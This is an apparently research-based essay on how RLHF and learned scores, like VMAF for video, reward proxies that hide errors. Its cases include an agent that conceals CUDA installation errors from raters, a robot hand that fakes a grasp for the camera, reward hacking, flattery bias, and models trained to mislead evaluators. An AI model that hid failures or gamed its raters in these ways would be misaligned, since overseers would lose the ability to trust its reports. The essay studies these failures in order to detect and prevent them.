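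Whether the system ends up worse off depends on where it started. If all four attributes had started at 3, for a total of 12, the last row would be an improvement, even though diversity and well-being have vanished. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving ignored attributes to their minimum may not be a bad choice. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the loss is certain and can be made arbitrarily large, but it requires that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that it might not be able to. He adds that the conditions exclude any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can do harm in those cases too. For example, when a chatbot answers a question about a canal, the worst it can do is get the answer wrong.

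The first theorem also assumes that the machine fully optimizes the proxy, whereas RLHF usually stops well short of that. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that using a KL penalty to limit optimization of an imperfect proxy can improve on the starting point even where unlimited optimization would be catastrophic. They prove only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, so developers can't use the result to decide when to stop.

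The most important assumption here is that every attribute uses up the resource, including the ignored ones. If a true statement takes no more effort than a false one, making the answer less accurate frees none of the resource, and the proof fails. The model then gains nothing by either lowering or improving its accuracy.

A model can gain by sacrificing quality even when its objective counts every attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and is meant to pursue both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If its objective gives meals too much weight, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up on satisfaction entirely. Similarly, a rater who notices a factual error but gives it too little weight could reward a model for neglecting facts. The paper shows that such objectives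 can exist, but not how likely training is to produce them.

### Dividing a fixed amount of effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory directly to AI training. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has several dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
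4. The agent has finite resources.
5. When an agent can combine tools, the combinations add new dimensions of quality.

They then assume that the agent behaves as if it gave each dimension an effective weight. For a dimension that the evaluation covers, this is

λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*,

and for one that it does not cover, it is only (1 − λ)*w*. Here *w* is how much the developers value the dimension and *r* is how much the evaluation rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to what the developers really want.

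Suppose an answer has one visible and one hidden dimension, and the developers value them equally, so *w* is 1 for both. If *r* is also 1 and λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for visible quality and 0.5 for hidden quality. Suppose also that the agent has 10 units of effort to divide between the two dimensions, and that the quality of each is the square root of the effort put into it, so each extra unit helps less than the one before.

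The developers would want 5 units on each dimension. The agent instead keeps moving effort to the visible dimension until the last bit of effort there is worth no more than it would be on the hidden one. With *v* units on visible quality and *h* on hidden quality, this happens when

1 / (2√*v*) = 0.5 / (2√*h*).

So √*v* is twice √*h*, and visible quality gets four times as much effort.

| Effort (visible, hidden) | Visible quality | Hidden quality | Total |
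|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8, 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |

Raters would see quality improve by 26%. Hidden quality falls by 37%, and the total by about 5%.

Wang and Huang define the distortion index as the effective weight divided by the true weight. Here it is 1 for visible quality and 0.5 for hidden quality. Dimensions outside the evaluation always have the lowest index, 1 − λ. Developers could estimate the index before releasing a model by measuring how the reward model's score responds to each kind of quality and asking experts or users how much each matters. For example, if raters struggle to tell a pleasing wrong answer from an unwelcome right one, the reward model may give too much weight to pleasing the user, and the index would predict sycophancy.

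However, one of their corollaries is wrong. It states that a visible dimension with an index below 1 gets too little effort, but an index is informative only in comparison with the others. If *r* were 0.8 in the example, the index for visible quality would be 0.9, yet the agent would still spend about 7.6 units on it instead of 5.

Wang and Huang also compare the agent with an ideal division of effort rather than with the base model, so their main result doesn't show that training makes the model give up hidden quality. Suppose the base model puts 5 units of effort into each dimension, and training increases its total effort. With 25 units in total, the trained model would put 20 into visible quality and 5 into hidden quality, so hidden quality would stay the same. With more than 25 units, hidden quality would improve, though by less than it could have.

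### More tools to check

The fifth axiom leads to a prediction about agents that use tools such as search engines and code interpreters. An evaluator has to check whether the agent used each tool properly and combined them properly. If each tool and each pair of tools needs one check, 5 tools require 15 checks, 20 tools require 210 and 100 tools require 5,050. An evaluator who makes two checks per tool covers 67% of the required checks with 5 tools, 19% with 20 and 4% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage shrinks towards zero if evaluation effort grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

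This does not mean that 96% of what matters would go unchecked. As Wang and Huang acknowledge, the number of dimensions depends on how an analyst divides up quality. A single test of the finished work can also expose faults in many combinations of tools at once. They reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. But in their own model, the developers' goal is a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions, and an agent trained on exactly that number would divide its effort perfectly. The evaluator therefore needs a score that falls when hidden quality falls, but it does not need to report more than one number.

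Their prediction is at least easy to test. Developers could give the same base model more and more tools, train each version, and measure the quality of something the evaluation left out.

### Is effort scarce for a language model?

A language model uses about as much computation to write "193" as to write "139". If it has firmly learned the canal's length, giving a wrong figure frees up nothing it could use to improve its prose. Simple recall therefore hardly involves the trade-off that a codec faces.

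Effort is more likely to be scarce when a task takes many steps. An agent with a limited number of tool calls might use them to test a program on unusual inputs, which a rater may never try, or to improve how its output looks. The model's parameters and training time are limited too.

Wang and Huang defend their resource axiom by pointing out that all computation is finite, but finite computation isn't always scarce. In their model, more effort always improves quality, so there is never enough of it, whereas many real tasks can be finished. Once an agent has looked up the length of the canal, looking it up again adds little. As in a codec, quality has to be given up only when resources are scarce, and the weights then determine what is given up first. Suppose that in the worked example each kind of quality stops improving after 5 units of effort. An agent with 10 units would complete both,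 even though it gives hidden quality only half the weight of visible quality. With 6 units, it would spend 4.8 on visible quality and 1.2 on hidden quality.

A shared budget should also affect the base model's answers. Among answers that took similar effort, the more polished ones should contain more hidden errors, because less effort was left for checking facts. Training that favours polish would then select the less accurate answers, even if it followed the ideal RLHF formula exactly. If the polished answers are just as accurate as the plain ones, a tradeoff between polish and accuracy is a less likely cause of errors that appear after training.

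### When visible quality brings hidden quality with it

Work that raters reward may also improve things they do not check. If raters check the canal's opening date, the model may learn to consult an encyclopedia, and the same article will give the length. Wang and Huang call this a free ride for hidden quality on visible quality. They argue that it reduces the distortion but cannot remove it unless the two kinds of quality are perfectly correlated.

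In some cases, incentives that are just as lopsided do no harm. Suppose that half of all effort spent on visible quality also counts towards hidden quality, and that the agent again has 10 units of effort. It would spend all of them on visible quality, which would reach 3.16, while hidden quality would reach √5, or 2.24. The total, 5.40, is higher than any other division of the effort would give, so the developers would have chosen this division too.

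Checking one fact can improve the accuracy of another that raters don't check, but only if the checked fact is hard to fake. If raters accept any plausible date, the model doesn't need to use the encyclopedia, so checking the date doesn't make the length more accurate.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A model can hide errors even without a shared budget, because hiding an error can take almost no extra effort. *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives the example of an AI agent that has to install a graphics driver on a user's computer and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. The rater reads only a log of what happened. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with an extra instruction that discards any error messages.

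A successful installation produces the same log with or without the extra instruction. After a failure, the normal log contains an error message, but the altered log contains nothing about CUDA, so the rater has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

This can go wrong, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. To the rater, a success is worth 6, a skipped installation 0, a failure with an error message −4, and a hidden failure −5, because it takes longer to diagnose. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the installation, so the rater values the log at −1.

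| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −1 |
| Installs it normally | 1 | 1 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Training on these judgments favours hiding errors, although a normal installation is better. CUDA fails just as often either way, but the rater no longer sees the failures, which is concealment in the sense used here. A more suspicious rater would remove the incentive. If the rater believed that more than 80% of missing messages meant a hidden failure, the silent log would look worse than the error message. In simulations of the original example, the agent's behaviour switched at the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

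### Inflating and overjustifying

*When Your AIs Deceive You* defines two ways that training on human ratings can fail, both based on raters misjudging how good an outcome is. The overestimation error is how much better the outcome looks to the rater than it is, or zero if it does not look better. The underestimation error is how much worse it looks, or zero if it does not look worse.

- **Deceptive inflation** means that, compared with a reference model, the trained model has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better to raters.
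- **Overjustification** means that the trained model has a lower average underestimation error but is actually worse.

Hiding the error messages is deceptive inflation because it raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 2. Deceptive inflation, like concealment, does not require intent.

A second installation example shows how a rater's distrust can lead to overjustification. Here, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and the user prefers a short log. If the rater suspects that silence means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to produce a long log that proves it did the work. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but the hour would have been better spent planning the next steps.

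The main theorem says that a model that only appears best to raters must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best model that raters would rate lower. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that raters choose, with some randomness, according to how good they believe each outcome is.

A model's apparent value equals its true value, plus its average overestimation error, minus its average underestimation error. The model that raters prefer has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the other model, so it must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. A higher overestimation error together with a higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation. A lower underestimation error together with a lower true value is called overjustification.

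The theorem does not cover neglect, because a model that leaves hidden errors alone may look exactly as good as one that corrects them. Deceptive inflation also does not always involve concealment. Suppose the rater in the effort example assumes that hidden quality is still 2.24 after the agent has moved from an even split to 8 and 2. The rater then values the work at 5.06, but its true value is 4.24, down from 4.47 under the even split. This fits the definition of deceptive inflation, but the agent has sacrificed hidden quality. Telling sacrifice from concealment still requires checking what the base model got right.

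Training can sometimes correct for what raters do not see. The paper tested this on four versions of the installation examples in which ordinary RLHF failed. An algorithm given the raters' exact beliefs found the best behaviour in three of them. In the fourth, it still hid the errors because the ratings did not contain enough information to rule this out.

### The cost of fixing an error

When raters penalize a visible error, a model can improve its rating by fixing the error or by disguising it. If a program crashes in front of the rater, finding the bug may take many attempts, while making the program print a plausible result may take one line. A limited budget encourages concealment in this case, because the model can put the effort it saves into something else that raters will notice. Wang and Huang conjecture, without proof, that sufficiently capable agents would even put effort into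 making their work harder to evaluate.

On easier tasks, the honest answer may also be the easiest to produce. A model that has learned the canal's length gains nothing by making up a different one. The incentive to conceal errors should therefore be strongest on tasks that the model finds difficult and the rater checks only superficially.

Admitting a failure usually takes little effort too. The agent that could not install CUDA can leave the error message in the log with no extra work. It hides the message only because the rater scores a reported failure at −4 and a silent log at −1. The agent would gain nothing by hiding the message if raters scored a reported failure at least as high as a silent log.

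## What changes when a learned score stands in for the rater?

The agent that hid its error messages gained because a rater misread the log. In most RLHF, though, a reward model scores the outputs, so a model can also gain from mistakes that only the reward model makes. Engineers working on image, audio and video codecs had this problem earlier. Testing every change with viewers and listeners was too slow, so they wrote programs to predict the results and tuned codecs to score well on those programs.

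### Programs that predict ratings

Engineers call such a program a perceptual metric. The four in this table all compare a copy with the original, and three weight each difference using human judgments.

| Metric | What it compares | What it learns from people |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM, for pictures | Brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches | Nothing, because the formula is fixed |
| LPIPS, for pictures | The responses of a neural network trained to recognize objects | How much weight to give each response |
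| PEAQ, for sound | The output of a simulated ear | How to turn several measurements into a listener's grade |
| VMAF, for video | Information and detail in each frame, along with motion | How to turn several measurements into a viewer's rating |

Netflix developed VMAF with university partners. It has become a de facto standard for testing and tuning video encoders, according to Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VMAF v1*. One of its developers describes the calculation in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (Li, 2020):

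1. Measure how much of the original's information a viewer could still get from the copy, at four levels of detail.
2. Measure how much of the original's fine detail is still there.
3. Measure how much the picture changes from one frame to the next.
4. Combine these numbers with a formula fitted to viewers' average ratings, and limit the result to between 0 and 100.

The first step compares matching patches of the two pictures. It finds the gain *g*, the factor by which the copy strengthens or weakens the original's pattern, and treats whatever the gain cannot explain as added noise. The score for one patch is

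log₂(1 + *g*²*S* / (*N* + *E*)) / log₂(1 + *S* / *E*),

where *S* is the variance of the original patch, *N* is the variance of the added noise, and *E* is a small amount of noise that represents the limits of human vision. The top of the fraction is the information a viewer gets from the copy, and the bottom is the information in the original. Here are three cases with invented numbers, where *S* is 15 and *E* is 1.

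| Copy | *g* | *N* | Information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0 | 4 bits | 1 |
| Compressed | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 bits | 0.70 |
| Contrast raised by half | 1.5 | 0 | 5.1 bits | 1.28 |

The last copy scores higher than a perfect one. The measure of fine detail can also go above 1, because its designers wrote a rule for contrast. If the balance between horizontal and vertical detail hardly changes, the program treats the picture as enhanced and counts the extra detail in full. The rule was reasonable, since people often prefer a picture with a bit more contrast. But Li acknowledges that VMAF overestimates quality when someone overdoes the enhancement.

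### Looking for a metric's mistakes

*Image Quality Assessment in the Modern Age* (2021) describes the usual way to check a metric, which is to choose some pictures, collect people's ratings of them, and see how well the metric agrees. In one such test, 20 to 25 people rated each of 779 damaged versions of 29 photographs, and SSIM matched their ratings much better than mean squared error did.

Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, argued that no collection of pictures could be large enough to test a metric fully, because the number of possible pictures is astronomical. They had a computer search for the metric's mistakes instead. The computer adds random noise to a photograph, then changes the noisy picture step by step to raise its SSIM score as far as possible while keeping the squared error the same. A second run lowers the SSIM score as far as possible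 under the same constraint. If people can easily see that one of the two resulting pictures is better, squared error has missed a visible difference, because it rates the pictures as equal. Swapping the two metrics tests SSIM in the same way.

Squared error and SSIM both failed. In one example, two pictures had the same squared error, but one looked very good and the other had lost many important structures. Two others had the same SSIM, although one had severe damage concentrated in a few places. Five viewers then compared 200 pairs. At low noise levels they could only guess. At higher levels they agreed on which picture was better when squared error was the same, but disagreed when SSIM was the same, so Wang and Simoncelli judged SSIM the better metric. The search can get stuck before it finds the worst case, so a metric that passes may still have serious flaws.

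Metrics that use neural networks have weaknesses too. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) ran the same contest between LPIPS and a simpler metric and found that they failed differently, with LPIPS producing smoother artifacts. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) applied the method to SSIM, LPIPS and several others.

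### Raising VMAF without improving the video

Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019), part of a Moscow State University team that runs annual comparisons of video codecs, noticed that VMAF reacted to contrast. In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, they applied two common contrast adjustments to four videos and used a program to search for the best settings. One adjustment raised VMAF from 68 to 74 on a time-lapse of a bay, while SSIM fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. They warned that a company could cheat in codec comparisons this way.

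Some of the same researchers later tried a wider range of adjustments on 618 videos (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021, *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*). The most effective one typically raised VMAF by about 50%, and by 219% at most. When the score rose by more than 50 points, the video usually looked worse. The researchers also asked 114 people to compare versions of six videos. When choosing between the original and an adjusted version, people picked the original 58% of the time, which the researchers took to mean that most pairs looked about the same. The adjustments had raised VMAF by an average of 46% on those videos.

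Netflix's response was a variant called NEG, for "no enhancement gain". It limits *g* to 1 and applies a similar limit to fine detail, so the high-contrast patch in the example would score 1 instead of 1.28. Li tested it on a single frame of video, with the upper limit of 100 switched off:

| Version of the frame | Standard VMAF | NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
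| Contrast spread out (histogram equalization) | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed normally | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed by an encoder tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The tuned encoder scores higher than the normal one on standard VMAF but lower on NEG. On two collections of ordinary compressed video, NEG agreed with viewers' ratings about as well as standard VMAF did. Ratings of ordinary video therefore could not have revealed the problem, because the two versions of VMAF differ mainly on enhanced pictures.

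NEG was only a partial fix. Siniukov and colleagues could still raise its score by about 6% on average and by up to 24%. In June 2026 Netflix released a new version of VMAF with NEG on by default, according to *VMAF v1*, thenote.app's summary of the announcement. Bampis and colleagues also fixed a mistake unrelated to cheating. At low bitrates, the old version tended to score higher-resolution video with visible compression artifacts above lower-resolution video without them. They blame this partly on the measure of fine detail, which penalizes lost detail but possibly not added blockiness.

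### Reward models as targets

A reward model has a harder task than VMAF because it has no original to compare an answer with. It also has to score answers unlike any that raters saw, since training changes what the language model writes.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained a model against a reward model that imitated a gold-standard one. As training continued, the imitation's score kept rising, but the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell, which they called overoptimization.

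Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain how a score can look trustworthy and still fail in this way. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars try to shorten everyone's journeys. Average speed is closely related to journey time in ordinary driving, but once the cars are trained to maximize average speed, the relationship breaks down and journeys take longer than before. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when a score correlates with the true goal on the base model's behaviour, but optimizing the score gives worse results on that goal than the base model did. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood sugar control, and in RLHF, where optimizing the score too much eventually produces nonsense.

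### Length, jargon, vagueness and flattery

Reward models also have subtler biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features of chatbot answers: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they prepared 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add, say, jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would probably appear in both.

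Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most of the judges were paid online workers, but the researchers judged the vague answers because those questions required knowledge of their field. Four reward models, all trained on one collection of ratings, then scored the same pairs.

| Feature | Reward models preferred the answer with more of it | People preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
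| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Lists | 89.5% | about as often |

The reward models were close to the human judges on flattery, but three chatbots that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers often use chatbots in place of human judges, so this bias can also enter training or testing.

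The ratings used to train the reward models help explain the results. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. This slight preference may have been for something that came with the jargon, such as more knowledgeable content. When the researchers isolated jargon, people mostly rejected it, but the reward models still chose it almost half the time because they had learned to treat jargon as quality itself instead of a clue to quality.

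To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took answers that raters had rejected, added one of the unwanted features, and trained the reward models to still rank the altered answers below the preferred ones. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the preference for long answers to 45.2%, for jargon to about 23% and for vague answers to 38.5%. Scores on a standard test of reward models fell by only about 1%. Correcting for flattery backfired slightly, since the reward models had not favored it more than people did. The method also requires someone to identify the flaw first. The study did not check whether the answers were true, so it shows which styles reward models prefer but not how many hidden errors they let through.

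### Rare answers with enormous scores

The KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from a flawed reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when this works in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an answer and *X* is the reward model's error.

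The result depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Stock market returns are an example. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, extreme values are much rarer.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the average true value without limit. This is because the ideal RLHF solution multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(*U*/β), where *U* is the learned score and β is the strength of the penalty. The score is the sum of the true value *V* and the error *X*, so this factor equals exp(*V*/β) times exp(*X*/β). When *V* and *X* are independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of *V*. The model therefore reaches the same true value as if it had trained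 on *V* alone, and the error only raises the score.

With a heavy-tailed error, a model can earn a very high average reward while remaining almost identical to the base model, because it only has to produce an answer with an extremely high score occasionally. Suppose the model raises the probability of scores above some threshold until they add at least 10 to the average reward. The table gives the KL divergence this requires for two error distributions. The probability of exceeding *t* is 1/*t*³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and e^(−*t*) in the light-tailed one.

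| Threshold | How often the model exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. In the second row, 99,999 out of 100,000 answers still come from the base model, so users get almost no benefit from training, although the average reward has risen sharply. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist whenever the reward is heavy-tailed. They do not show that training would find one, and they point out that this failure cannot happen if the reward has an upper limit.

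They then measured the rewards that two publicly available reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a chatbot. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. Producing the search's best text 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13. These results are evidence about the total reward rather than the error, which nobody can measure without knowing the true value. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

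If the errors are light-tailed, independence would rule out the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that errors and true value are not independent. They give an example in which the reward is accurate for very good and very bad answers but erratic for middling ones. Selecting the highest rewards then yields middling answers that got lucky. If *V* follows a standard bell curve and the errors affect only answers with *V* between −1 and 1, stricter selection can never push the average much above 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because answers near the top of the middling range need the least luck.)

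Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows far more when a model makes rare outputs common. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a KL divergence of about 0.08 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. In their experiments, the new penalty often led to better results on the true goal, and its strength was easier to set.

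### Which of these errors can people see?

A different penalty or a limit on the reward would do little to prevent an answer that gives the length of the Suez Canal as 139 kilometres. The base model already writes that answer fairly often, so it isn't strange text, and its reward is the same as the correct answer's rather than enormous. In the notation of Kwa and colleagues, *U* is the same for both answers while *V* is lower for the wrong one, so *X* must be higher by exactly the difference. Independence between *X* and *V* fails for every hidden error, because *X* has to be higher to offset the lower *V*.

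Some flaws belong to the learned score alone, such as high scores for repeated tokens or harsh contrast. These usually lead to errors that people notice, so new ratings can correct them. But when the reward model learned a flaw from its raters, new ratings from the same people only confirm it. Siniukov and colleagues found a visual equivalent in which viewers ranked one kind of altered video, with its brightness range remapped, above the original. The team observed that people choose the more attractive picture, so a fair test also needs a metric for how closely the copy matches the original.

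Fresh ratings and an answer key can together show what kind of flaw a training run has exploited:

| Why the reward rose | Fresh ratings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model likes something that raters dislike | Fall | Often falls |
| The reward model repeats the raters' mistakes | Rise | Falls |
| The reward model happens to prefer one of two answers that look equally good | Stay the same | Rises or falls |

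The last row is an exception to the usual pattern because a flaw in the score alone produces errors that raters cannot see. In the earlier example, the base model gives the canal's correct length, 193 kilometres, three times as often as 139, and raters cannot tell which is right. A real reward model is a neural network, and because the two answers are different inputs, it may score one slightly higher by accident. If β is 0.1 and the wrong length scores 0.2 higher, ideal training multiplies the ratio of wrong to right answers by 7.4, which raises the share of wrong answers from 25% to 71%. If the right length scores 0.2 higher instead, the share falls to 4%.

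The average of those two results is about 38%, so accidents that are equally likely to go either way still increase hidden errors on questions the base model usually gets right, but reduce them on questions it usually gets wrong. A difference of 0.2 means that the reward model predicts raters will prefer the wrong length 55% of the time, when they actually prefer it 50% of the time. Telling those two figures apart reliably would take about 400 comparisons of this one pair of answers.

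## Has training on ratings been shown to make errors harder to notice?

An early example comes from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI agents by repeatedly showing a person two short clips of an agent's behaviour and asking which came closer to the goal. The agents learned from a reward model fitted to the person's choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

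The person watching could not see this robot's failure, though they would have noticed if it had flailed about at random. This is concealment on a small scale, and a better view was enough to end it. But OpenAI gives no figures for how often it happened, and a trick of perspective has no obvious equivalent in a chatbot's answer. Researchers can test for concealment in text by comparing people's verdicts on a chatbot's answers with an answer key, before and after the chatbot's training.

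### Judging the same model before and after

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, reports a direct test of this kind, with 150 hours of human evaluation. In the reading task, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In the programming task, the model writes a program to solve a puzzle. The benchmark has an average of 34 tests per puzzle, each of which runs the program on one input and checks the result. The program counts as correct only if it passes all of the puzzle's tests.

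The base models were versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder with 7 billion parameters each, which were small even at the time. Wen and colleagues trained them with three kinds of reward:

- For the reading task, a specialized reward model that had learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages.
- Also for the reading task, a general reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.
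- For programming, a simple rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

The programming rule was meant to imitate the evaluators, who in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Its results correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The correlation between the verdicts and true correctness was weaker (0.49).

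For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. These evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide, while most people would need about 15 minutes to read all of it. For the programming task, ten university students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an output. The researchers paid them more for correct verdicts, and had dropped applicants who did badly or carelessly in a trial round.

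Training hardly changed how many answers were correct, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts considerably:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

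In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, though they were not very good at the reading task to begin with.

A false positive rate can rise under neglect as well as concealment. Wen and colleagues' calculation rules out neglect as the explanation because it includes only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each comparison. Each reading question had only two possible answers, so both versions must have picked the same wrong one, and only the argument for it had changed. Evaluators accepted these errors more often after training, which supports concealment. The result also fits the definition of deceptive inflation, since the trained model looked better to evaluators and they overestimated it more often.

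Several checks make other explanations less likely. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after, and on programming they spent slightly longer (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The share of wrong verdicts rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the increase was barely significant by the usual standard.

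Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. Because the reward depended only on the answer, the arguments on the reading task were often so unconvincing that evaluators chose "unsure". This suggests that wrong answers became persuasive because training rewarded approval, or something close to it, and not because of reinforcement learning alone.

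### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. On a question about funding for open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with invented quotations about how many millions or billions such publishing would add to national economies, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The base model's made-up evidence was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to its answer.

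Real quotations could mislead people too, and looking them up doesn't help much if the problem is what the model left out. One question was whether the Belphins, the rulers in a science fiction story, were robots or an alien race. The base model and the trained model both wrongly chose the alien race and quoted the story in support. Evaluators saw that the base model's quotation did not support its answer, but they accepted the trained model's quotations as the evidence they needed.

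The base model's arguments also tended to contain contradictions that exposed its errors. In one case, the argument began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its faulty reasoning was subtler. A rater who checks for contradictions would have caught more errors before training than after, even though training had not improved the answers.

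In programming, evaluators wrote three to five tests for each program. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them, whereas the base model's typically failed the first. The trained model wrote longer stretches of tangled code with fewer separate functions, which made its programs harder to follow, so evaluators had to rely on tests. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

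These examples also raise the possibility of sacrifice. One wrong program from the trained model passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the base model's wrong program for the same puzzle passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. But in another case, the base model's program passed none of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. The paper counts each program as either right or wrong and does not report the average share of tests passed, so it cannot show whether the wrong programs got worse.

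Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the misleading programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had tested such a probe on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. It scored 99.3% at separating flawed programs from sound ones, where guessing would score 50%. On the model trained with RLHF, even an improved version did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that a sleeper agent's internal activity changes when it responds to the trigger, while an ordinary model that writes a bad program may contain no signal that the program is bad. If so, a method that detects deliberately trained deception would be of little use for detecting this kind of error.

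### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. They first reran the reading task with the general reward model and saw the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time regardless of the question, A in some runs and B in others. The original team's released base model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

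The likely cause was missing text. During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it judged that the remaining text did not settle the answer for 86% to 88% of the questions. A model that guessed on these questions and got all the others right would score only about 57%. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

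The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The code cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read, but they did not test this.

They then repeated the reading experiment with full passages for both models. They used a newer base model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 cannot take in more than 4,096 tokens at once, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

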